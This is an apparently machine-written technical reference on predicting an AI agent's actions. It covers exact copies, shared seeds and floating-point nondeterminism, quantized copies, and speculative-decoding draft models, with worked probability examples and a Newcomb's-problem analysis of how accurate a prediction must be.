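# Predicting an AI Agent by Running a Copy of It or by Using a Cheaper Model

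## What it takes to predict an AI agent

Predicting an AI agent, here called the *target*, means working out what it will do in a given situation before it acts. Because the target is software, anyone who holds the files that define it can start a second copy, give it the input the original is about to face, and look at the answer. This is called *emulation*, and it is exact in principle but often takes a lot of compute. The alternative is a *surrogate*, which is any stand-in that takes less compute to run, such as a small model trained to answer as the target does. The predictor may be a company testing its own product, or another AI agent that has to bargain with the target, hand it work or rely on its help.

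Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what produces an agent's behaviour and what counts as a correct prediction.

### From text to action

Many current agents have a large language model at their core. A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of *tokens* (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and returns, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A second routine, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The longer text goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

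Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-support agent is handling a refund dispute and has four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. (A real system would split each of these names into several tokens.) The model gives the four candidates raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns each score z into a probability:

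p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the *temperature*, which the operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the top candidate.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A *greedy* decoder, which is what "temperature zero" usually means, always picks the most probable token. A *sampling* decoder picks each token at random, weighted by its probability, so at temperature 1 this agent would escalate the case in about one run out of five.

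The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose entire output is determined by a starting number, the *seed*. Two copies with the same weights (the learned numbers that define a model), text, decoder and seed compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its text, so the texts still match and the next token will be the same too, and so on at every later step. This assumes that the arithmetic gives identical results on both machines. On shared servers it may not, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is picked.

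An agent is a model in a loop with tools. In each round, a program assembles the model's input text from instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and a list of available tools. The model generates a reply, which the program interprets as an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and starts the next round. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines the *trajectory* of a run as the full sequence of these messages, including the tools' outputs, since those outputs shape the later steps as much as the model's replies do.

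Emulating an agent requires its weights, hidden instructions and stored memory. The copy must also receive the same tool results, but a live database may return something different an hour later.

### The range of methods

Emulation takes about as much computation as the target's own run, because it repeats that run, and each new prediction requires another one. A predictor can reduce the computation while keeping the target's weights. One way is to compress the copy. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, *pruning* sets some weights to zero, and other methods drop whole layers of the network. Another way is to run the full model with less reasoning. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Every token in that chain takes computation, so a predictor can use less by cutting the chain short.

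A cheaper option is to predict the target with a separate model that has its own weights. *Distillation* trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher, or on the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry more information than the one token it picked. Someone who has neither the target's weights nor its probabilities can still train an *imitator* on its answers alone. The option that takes the least preparation is to skip training, describe the target and its situation to a different model, and ask that model to guess what the target will do.

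This ordering is rough. A student must be trained before its first prediction but costs very little to run afterwards, so it suits somebody who needs thousands of predictions and is wasteful for somebody who needs only one. A large general-purpose model needs no training but may well cost more per question than a small student.

Access can matter more than price. An agent that deals with another company's agent will rarely have that agent's weights. It may be able to send the same question to the provider's public service and get a fresh run of the target's model, but without the private instructions or full control of the randomness. Some providers offer a seed setting, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these providers may promise only best-effort reproducibility.

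### Three levels of agreement

*Agreement* is the share of cases in which the predictor's output equals the target's. One can measure it per token, per action, or per final decision (such as whether a customer gets a refund), and the three results can differ widely.

Suppose a surrogate picks the same token as the target 99% of the time. If the misses are independent, the two models' 200-token answers will match completely with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. Most of the misses will be harmless, such as "however" instead of "but", though a few will change what the agent does. For example, the call that looks up an order and the call that escalates a case differ by a handful of tokens, and those tokens determine whether a human takes over the complaint.

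An agent can also word its messages differently from run to run while using much the same tools. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 tool-using tasks and compared the runs. Fewer than 5% of the final messages were identical word for word, so scoring predictions by exact wording would reject nearly all the good ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the arguments passed to tools (search terms, dates, message texts) scored 0.69 and the sequences of tools scored 0.87. This is a small benchmark by one independent researcher, using older models, so the ordering deserves more weight than the exact values. Yagubyan also found that variation in the choice of tools predicted whether an agent failed at its task, while variation in the arguments did not.

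Two runs of the same agent can reach the same final answer through different sequences of tool calls, as Mehta (2026) points out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.

A copy can also score exactly as well as its original on a test and still be a mediocre predictor of it. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized models with the originals on seven standard tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip roughly cancel because models tend to choose wrong answers by a narrower margin, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of them. When a four-bit copy of Llama 2 70B took a broad multiple-choice exam, 5.0% of the originally correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones did. The flip counts leave out changes from one wrong answer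 to another, which would raise them by 20 to 40% on multiple-choice tests. On school mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, 12 to 30% of answers flipped. These models are old, but the reasoning does not depend on their age.

A copy's token probabilities can differ from the original's without changing any choice, as long as the same token stays most likely. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how such differences relate to changes in the top token, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the *total variation* between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences (the median ratio was 1.05). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers publish more often, is a much less reliable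 guide. The share of changed tokens grows roughly with its square root, at a rate that varied fourfold across models and texts. A divergence published for one test text therefore gives only a rough idea of how many tokens a compressed copy will change on another. Felicio did not study how changed tokens lead to changed answers.

### Self-agreement

A target that samples its tokens does not always agree with itself. *Self-agreement* is how often it matches itself when somebody runs it again on the same input. For a single choice with probabilities p_i, two independent runs coincide with probability Σ p_i². For the support agent at temperature 1 that is

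0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019² ≈ 0.47

and at temperature 0.5 it is about 0.76 (own arithmetic). A perfect copy with the wrong seed would therefore miss this agent's next step more than half the time at temperature 1. A surrogate that scored 45% there would be almost as good as the real thing, while the same 45% against a greedy target would be dismal.

Self-agreement is the practical limit on accuracy for a predictor that uses a single run as its guess and cannot reproduce the target's random draws or numerical noise. Running the copy many times and always predicting the most frequent result is somewhat more accurate, but multiplies the cost. This method is right as often as the most likely option occurs, which is 64% of the time in the example. Yagubyan compares runs in pairs, while Mehta measures the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so their figures are not directly comparable.

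### Predicting step by step, or from the start

Agents act over many steps, and a predictor's score depends on whether it is given the agent's true history as it goes. In *teacher-forced* prediction, the predictor uses the agent's true history so far to predict each step, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. In *free-running* prediction, it bases each prediction on its own earlier ones.

Both terms come from the training of models that predict sequences. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) describes the trade-off in time-series forecasting: a network that always receives the true previous value learns faster, but it is never trained on the imperfect inputs it will have to use later. A single error can then make the next context unlike anything seen in training, which makes further errors more likely. Researchers have disputed how much this matters for generated text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters*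 (2022) concludes that errors do accumulate in models trained this way, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture the accumulation.

For an agent the difference can be large. Suppose a surrogate predicts 90% of the target's actions correctly when given the true history, and a case takes ten actions. If the misses are independent, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9^10, about 35% (own arithmetic). After its first miss, a free-running surrogate is working from a history that never happened, and its accuracy on the remaining steps may fall well below 90%. It may still reach the same decision as the target if several routes lead there. Even the target's own model has this problem without the seed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

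The right score to use depends on when someone has to make the prediction. Someone who watches the target work and needs to predict only its next move can use the teacher-forced score, but someone who must decide before the target starts needs the free-running score. Felicio's token counts are all teacher-forced.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

A thought experiment from decision theory, the study of rational choice, provides a way to calculate how accurate a prediction needs to be. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Someone faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what they will choose, and has put the $1,000,000 in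 the opaque box only if it guessed that they would take that box alone.

| | Predictor guessed one box | Predictor guessed both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theorists* hold that a choice should be judged by what it causes. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and in either column of the table taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. They therefore take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the argument that this holds even when the prediction is certain to be right, because the choice still cannot affect what is in the box. The main objection is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some grant that, before the predictor makes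 its guess, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box.

*Evidential decision theorists* treat their own choice as evidence of what the predictor guessed, and for them accuracy matters. Write M for the million, T for the thousand and p for the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the person makes. Someone who takes the opaque box alone can expect pM. Someone who takes both gets T for sure, and M as well if the predictor was wrong, which comes to (1−p)M + T. Taking one box is the better bet when

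pM > (1−p)M + T

Adding pM to both sides gives 2pM > M + T, and dividing by 2M gives

p > (1 + T/M) / 2

With T = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000 the *break-even accuracy* is 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is good enough.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that even an imperfect replica of the chooser could serve as the predictor, though he would himself take both boxes. He states the condition more generally, requiring the threshold to be exceeded by the average of two figures, the predictor's accuracy when the person takes one box and its accuracy when the person takes both. Averaging rules out a predictor whose guesses carry no information about the individual. For example, if 99% of people take one box, a predictor that always guesses "one box" is right 99% of the time. But it is right about all of the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers,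 so its average is 50%, which is below even 50.05% (own arithmetic).

The accuracy a prediction needs depends on the payoffs, so a surrogate can be accurate enough for one bargain but not for another. If the transparent box holds $500,000, so that T/M = 0.5, the break-even accuracy rises to 75%. With a predictor that is right 70% of the time, the one-boxer's expected payoff is then $700,000 and the two-boxer's is $800,000, whereas with $1,000 in the transparent box the same predictor would have favoured the one-boxer by $700,000 to $301,000 (own arithmetic).

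## Running the same model twice

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt often produce different text, even with greedy decoding, where an exact copy should predict the target perfectly because there is no random seed to match.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how often runs of the same model can differ. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City".

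The best guess at the exact wording of the next run is the most common text, which on these figures would be right 7.8% of the time (own arithmetic). But a prediction that the model would say Feynman was born in New York City would almost always be right, since Queens is part of the city.

### How other people's traffic changes the answer

Computers store a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. It can store 1,230 and 23.4 exactly, but it has to round their sum, 1,253.4, to 1,250. Because the machine may round after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different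 totals.

A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to compute each token's score, usually on a graphics processor (GPU) with many cores that work at the same time. A small program called a *kernel* divides the work among the cores, and the best division depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep all the cores busy, so each core can do a whole sum by itself. Some cores would be idle with a small batch, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and adds up the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

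The server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size changes the order of addition, which changes the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the two runs then continue from different texts.

Some researchers disagree about this account. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to parallel threads that may execute in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. In the operations that generate text, the order of additions usually does not depend on which core finishes first.

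According to Thinking Machines Lab, the server is deterministic, but its input includes all the other requests in the batch. Someone with a private copy can reproduce the target's weights and prompt, but to predict its answer reliably, they would also need to know how busy the target's server will be when it answers. If answers varied because the cores finished in a random order, even the target's own server could not reliably repeat an answer.

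### What identical runs cost

*Batch-invariant* kernels fix this problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are somewhat slower because they cannot switch to the fastest division of work for each batch. Suppose *attention* (the operation that relates each token to the ones before it) must add up contributions from 1,000 earlier tokens. A normal kernel might divide them into four pieces of 250 because that happens to keep the cores busy. A batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed piece size, such as 256, so it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

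Thinking Machines Lab measured how much determinism slows a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. The deterministic versions therefore took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long (own arithmetic), although the company had not put much effort into optimizing its kernels.

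The slowdown can be larger when only some users need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which required determinism. All 11 had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell by 56%. A faster approach, described in *CoRun* (2026), pads the batches so that ordinary kernels always do the work in the same way. It produced 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference.

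vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now have deterministic modes, but these do not cover everything that a server varies. Servers also change how they split long prompts and when they reuse stored results from earlier ones. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both modes still produced mismatched scores in tests that varied these things along with the batch size.

Developers have their own reason to want exact copies. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates text and another updates the model's weights. Small numerical differences between the two mean the model learns from the output of a slightly different model. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, training collapsed partway through when nothing corrected for this, but went smoothly when the two programs matched bit for bit or when a standard statistical correction was used. DeepSeek-V4's training software uses batch-invariant kernels,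 according to *Vosti*.

### Number formats and hardware

Another way to reduce the problem is to keep more digits. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 bits of each number's significant digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. On a standard set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its outputs differed between set-ups in 16-bit precision (BF16), compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision (FP32). In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% on one set-up, so it chose "know" as the next word. On another set-up, it chose "have", which was more likely by a hundredth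 of a percentage point.

Long reasoning gives such near-ties more chances to occur. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points, and the length of a typical answer varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that did not reason at length, accuracy varied by less than 2 points and length by 100 to 200 tokens. However, Yuan and colleagues also capped those models' answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 32,768.

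FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. The team's compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 as needed. It kept the share of diverging outputs below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the number format by running the same models on the same GPU in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs within one format gave identical outputs, but 49 to 100% of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and the task. The accumulated rounding error was about the same size whether or not the outputs diverged. Diverging and matching outputs differed instead in the gap between the top two tokens' scores. In a test on TinyLlama, a very small model, the median gap was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 at comparable points in texts that remained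 identical.

The final results changed much less than the wording. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short computer programs in the two formats, only 26% of its outputs were identical, but 98% of the programs gave the same result when the researchers ran them. Its results were less consistent in school mathematics. It was right in one format and wrong in the other on 19 of 100 problems, although its overall accuracy was almost the same in both (27% and 28%). Llama-3.2-3B, which solved about two-thirds of the problems, had such mismatches on 2% of them. The higher rate for Qwen may therefore reflect its uncertainty about its answers, but Du and colleagues say it would take a wider range of models to tell.

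Bit-for-bit copies are possible if one party controls the whole setup. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fixed the type of GPU, the driver, the software libraries, the kernels and the seed, then ran 1,000 prompts on two machines. All 10,000 runs matched exactly. At one point in testing, faulty memory broke the match, and the team had to turn on error correction. Runs on an older type of GPU never matched runs on the newer one, but the test compared the scores as well as the tokens. The scores differed by about 0.0000001, so a run could fail even if every word was the same.

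Alves and colleagues report that their kernels run at 95 to 98% of the speed of standard kernels, a far smaller loss than Thinking Machines Lab found. These are a company's own figures for its own platform, and they compare kernel speeds, whereas Thinking Machines Lab timed a whole server.

### Copying the distribution and copying the draw

When the target samples its tokens, a copy can be exact in two senses. It can copy only the *distribution*, giving every option the same probability as the target, or it can also copy the *draw*, making the same random choice.

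Suppose a target chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A copy that chooses independently will match it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), as often as two runs of the target match each other.

| Method | Chance of matching the target |
| --- | --- |
| One independent copy | 58% |
| Majority of many independent copies | 70% |
| One copy with the target's seed | Nearly 100% |

Running more copies improves accuracy, but each run costs money. The majority choice of three copies matches the target 61% of the time, and the majority choice of eleven matches it 67% of the time (own arithmetic). Accuracy can't exceed 70%, which is how often the target makes its more common choice.

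Running independent copies shows about how often the target makes each choice, but not which choice it will make on a particular run. If the target chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a single copy correctly predicts 70% of the A choices and 30% of the B choices. The average of these two rates, which is the measure Lewis used for Newcomb's problem, is 50%. Taking the majority prediction of many copies does not raise this average.

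If the decision is a single token, one pass through the model gives the probabilities directly, without running many copies. This does not work for an agent that reasons before it decides, because the reasoning is sampled too, and different chains of reasoning can lead to different probabilities for A and B. Estimating the overall 70% then requires repeated runs.

### Sharing the seed

To copy the draw, two installations must turn the same seed into the same choice even though their scores differ slightly. Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use a sampling method that is good at this, called *Gumbel-max*. For each token i, the program takes the model's score ℓ_i and uses the seed to generate a random number g_i. It then picks the token with the largest value of

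ℓ_i + T × g_i

where T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the program can make one from a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 as −ln(−ln u). With this choice of noise, each token wins with exactly the probability that the standard temperature formula gives it.

Two installations with the same seed add the same noise to every token. They can choose different tokens only if rounding changes which total is largest, which requires the top two totals to be very close.

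In the 70/30 example at temperature 1, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model picks B when the noise favours B by more than that, which happens in 30% of draws. If rounding shrinks the gap to 0.81 in the copy, the copy differs from the target only when the noise favours B by between 0.81 and 0.85, which happens in about 0.8% of draws (own arithmetic). A shift of 0.04 is realistic, since Du and colleagues estimated a typical shift of about that size between BF16 and FP16 in TinyLlama.

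In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used shared seeds to check whether a company that serves a model is running the one it advertises. They generated hundreds of thousands of tokens from each of three open models at temperature 1, on various hardware and software. They then worked out which token a trusted reference installation would have produced at each position.

| What generated the text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
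| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same set-up as the reference, same seed | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Other GPUs or software, same seed | 99% | 99% | 95–98% |
| 8-bit weights, same seed | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 4-bit weights, same seed | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Original weights, different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The researchers' headline figure of over 98% of tokens matching holds for the two smaller models but not for every set-up of the third. With a different seed, even the original weights matched only 76 to 85% of tokens, which is still far above 58% because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain. The 4-bit copies with the right seed matched more tokens than the original weights did with a different one, so the seed mattered more than the exact weights for predicting single tokens.

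All of these figures are teacher-forced, meaning that the reference installation processes text the provider has already produced. It can therefore process all the positions at once, typically with three to five times the throughput of generating the text. This suits an auditor, who checks the text afterwards, but a predictor has to answer before the target does, so it must generate the text itself. If mismatches are independent, a copy that matches 99% of tokens will make its first error after about 100 tokens on average, compared with about 12 tokens at 92% and about 5 at 80% (own arithmetic).

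Karvonen and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, the seed and the details of how the provider's software turns the seed into noise. A company can have all of these for its own agent, but an outsider needs the target's operator to disclose them. If the operator picks the seed only when the target starts to run, nobody can know it in advance.

### Quantized copies

A quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is the closest substitute for an exact copy. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits (own arithmetic), so the quantized copy can run on much cheaper hardware.

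In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, moving to 8-bit weights lowered token agreement by about 2 percentage points for the two smaller models, and moving to 4-bit weights lowered it by about 7. These models are recent, but the tests measured agreement on tokens rather than answers. The most direct evidence about answers is still Dutta and colleagues' count of flips in older models. Their test closest to an agent's work used mathematics problems that take several steps of reasoning, and up to 30% of those answers flipped.

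Quantization may not have caused all of those changes. Du and colleagues saw 2% and 19% of mathematics answers flip between two 16-bit formats, without any quantization. The models and tasks were different, so one set of figures can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. A fair test of a 4-bit copy would compare it with a second full-precision run on different hardware, since that run would not match the target perfectly either.

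A quantized copy is easy to tell apart from the original. Karvonen and colleagues penalized each token by how far it fell short of the token the reference would have picked, then averaged the penalties over a batch. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a batch from the 4-bit model scores worse than a batch from a faithful installation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.87 with 30 tokens, 0.98 with 100 and over 0.999 with 300. At the rates in the table, a 4-bit copy of one of the smaller models would miss about 24 tokens out of 300, and a faithful installation about 3 (own arithmetic).

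The seed-based test works because it checks the random draws used in sampling. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how probable the text is on average under the reference model. The researchers defeated this simpler test by adjusting the 4-bit model's temperature until the averages matched, but the seed-based test still caught the substitution.

Someone who rents a copy of an open model may not get the version they expect. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One was close to the 16-bit reference, and another behaved like the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three diverged further. Two of those used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference and does not mean that their answers were worse. The difference would still matter for predicting an agent, because a copy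 with a different system prompt is predicting a slightly different target.

Whether a 4-bit copy is good enough depends on how the target chooses. If the target picks A 70% of the time and quantization lowers the copy's probability of A to 65%, one run of the copy without the seed matches the target 56% of the time instead of 58%. The majority of many runs is still A, which is right 70% of the time (own arithmetic), so full precision would gain very little. Quantization can do more harm when the target is greedy and the options are close. A greedy target that gives A 52% and B 48% picks A every time, so a quantized copy that gives B the higher probability will pick B every time and always be wrong.

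## Small models that draft a large model's next words

Companies that serve large language models often save time by running a small model alongside the large one to predict what it will write. In *speculative decoding*, a small *draft model* guesses the next few tokens, the large model checks all the guesses at once, and the server keeps the ones that pass. Because the large model checks every guess, the technique also measures, token by token, how well the small model predicts the large one.

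### Draft, check, correct

A language model must run once for each token it generates, but it can compute the probabilities at every position in existing text in a single run. That run often takes little longer than a run for one token, because the slow part is usually reading the weights from memory, and the processor has spare capacity for arithmetic.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this to check a draft in rounds:

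1. The draft model generates a few tokens, one after another. Their number is written γ.
2. The target processes the text so far plus the γ drafted tokens in one run, which gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. The server goes through the draft from left to right. If the target gave a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it probability q, the server accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q).
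4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft. It picks a replacement at random from the tokens that the draft model underrated, each weighted by p − q.
5. If the server accepts the whole draft, the target's run also supplies one extra token.

In this example, a draft model rates the same four options as the customer-support agent from the start of this reference, but a little differently. The agent's probabilities are at temperature 1, rounded to whole percentages.

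| | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (p) | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 100% |
| Draft model (q) | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Smaller of the two | 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 82% |
| p − q, where positive | 14% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 18% |

The draft model proposes "escalate" 35% of the time, and the server accepts that proposal with probability 20/35, so the agent escalates 20% of the time, exactly as it would without a draft. The draft model underrates "look up order", so the server accepts it whenever the draft model proposes it, which is 50% of the time. The server also rejects the draft 18% of the time and then picks "look up order" as the replacement with probability 14/18, which adds 14% and brings the total to 64%.

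The same reasoning works for any token. Accepted proposals produce it with probability min(p, q), replacements add p − min(p, q), and the sum is p. A poor draft model slows the server, but the output still follows the target's distribution.

Somebody who has the target's weights can use this method to run a faithful copy in less time. It does not save computation, because the target's work on rejected tokens is wasted. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that the method produces text 3.69 times as fast but takes 1.63 times as much arithmetic when each draft has five tokens and the draft model's tokens pass 80% of the time. These figures ignore the draft model's own time and arithmetic.

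Speculative decoding also makes it harder to copy the target's random draws. The standard method uses random numbers to generate the draft, to accept or reject it, and to choose replacements. The final text therefore depends on what the draft model proposed, and a copy with the target's seed but a different draft model can produce different text. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) describes a variant that avoids this. The variant chooses the target's token by the Gumbel-max method, with noise fixed in advance, and then checks whether the draft contained that token. The text is the same as it would have been without a draft.

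### The acceptance rate

The *acceptance rate*, written α, is the probability that the server accepts a drafted token. The draft model proposes token x with probability q(x), and the server accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so

α = Σ q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, which gives

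α = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The term after the minus sign is the total variation, the measure that Felicio found tracks changes in the top token of compressed models. In the example it is 18%, so α is 82%.

Each round produces at least one token, because the target supplies either a replacement or an extra. It produces a second if the first drafted token passes, which has probability α, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If every token has the same independent chance of passing, the expected number of tokens per round is

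1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.82 and five drafted tokens, that comes to 3.87 (own arithmetic). *D-REAL* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that does not assume independence. For each drafted token, it takes the probability that the large model accepts that token and all the ones before it, then adds up these probabilities.

In the terms of the previous section, the acceptance rate α measures how well the draft model copies the distribution, not how often it copies the draw. If someone draws one guess from the draft model in the example and the target then makes its own random choice, the guess will be right about 40% of the time (own arithmetic), although α is 82%. Even an exact copy of the target, which has an α of 100%, would match the target only 47% of the time if it made its own random choice. α is an upper limit on how often the two models'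 choices can match, because they can't both pick a given token more often than the model less likely to pick it does.

Greedy decoding removes this difference. The draft model proposes its top token, and the server accepts it only if it matches the target's top token, so the acceptance rate is the share of tokens on which the two models agree.

### The first measurements

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, using smaller versions of it to write the drafts. These are their results for translating English into German at temperature 1.

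| Draft model | Acceptance rate | Speed compared with no draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 77 million parameters | 0.62 | 2.6× |
| 250 million | 0.68 | 2.4× |
| 800 million | 0.71 | 1.4× |

A draft model ten times the size agreed with the target only 9 percentage points more often, and it took so long to run that most of the speed-up disappeared. With greedy decoding, the smallest model had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and gave a 3.4× speed-up.

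The team also measured acceptance rates for LaMDA, a conversational model with 137 billion parameters. At temperature 1, the rate was 0.57 for a draft model with 100 million parameters, more than a thousand times smaller than LaMDA, and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Even a table that predicted each token from the one before it had a rate of 0.20 on the translation task. All these models are obsolete, but the results show that much of a large model's text is easy to guess.

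### A reasoning model and its two drafts

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives a draft model many more chances to go wrong. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, tested whether drafts get worse as the reasoning gets longer. The target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's much larger R1. One draft model was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, also trained to imitate R1, and the other was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant of the same size. Neither draft model had been trained on the target's output.

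Meng ran the target on all 500 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer and five drafted tokens per round. Meng tested each draft model with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 0.6. The four combinations of draft model and decoding method produced about 1.78 million rounds.

Meng split the rounds for each problem into an earlier and a later half to avoid comparing hard problems with easy ones. The share of drafted tokens accepted was higher in the later half in all four combinations, by about 3 percentage points with the same-family draft model and 6 to 7 points with the other one. Between 30 and 45% of the rise came from the later parts of a solution containing more numbers and operators, which are easy to predict.

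These figures leave out answers that ran to 16,000 tokens or more. The target had usually got stuck in a loop, repeatedly checking its own work, in 46 problems under greedy decoding and 16 under sampling. Acceptance of the draft model's tokens was near 0.99 in these loops, so including them would have inflated late acceptance. Few of the remaining solutions were very long. Under sampling, only 33 problems reached 8,000 tokens and 11 reached 12,000, and the study supports no conclusion beyond that length.

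On the first 100 problems, sampled at temperature 0.6, the draft model from the same family had an acceptance rate of 0.922. At that rate, the formula predicts 4.94 tokens per round (this report's calculation), and Meng measured 4.97. Treating each token as an independent trial therefore predicts the average round length well, at least for this pair of models.

Across all 500 problems, the server accepted on average 3.94 of the five drafted tokens per round from the same-family draft model and 2.67 from the other. By the same formula, the second figure corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 0.80 (own arithmetic). The two draft models are the same size, so the difference comes from their training methods and data.

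### Words that change the course of an argument

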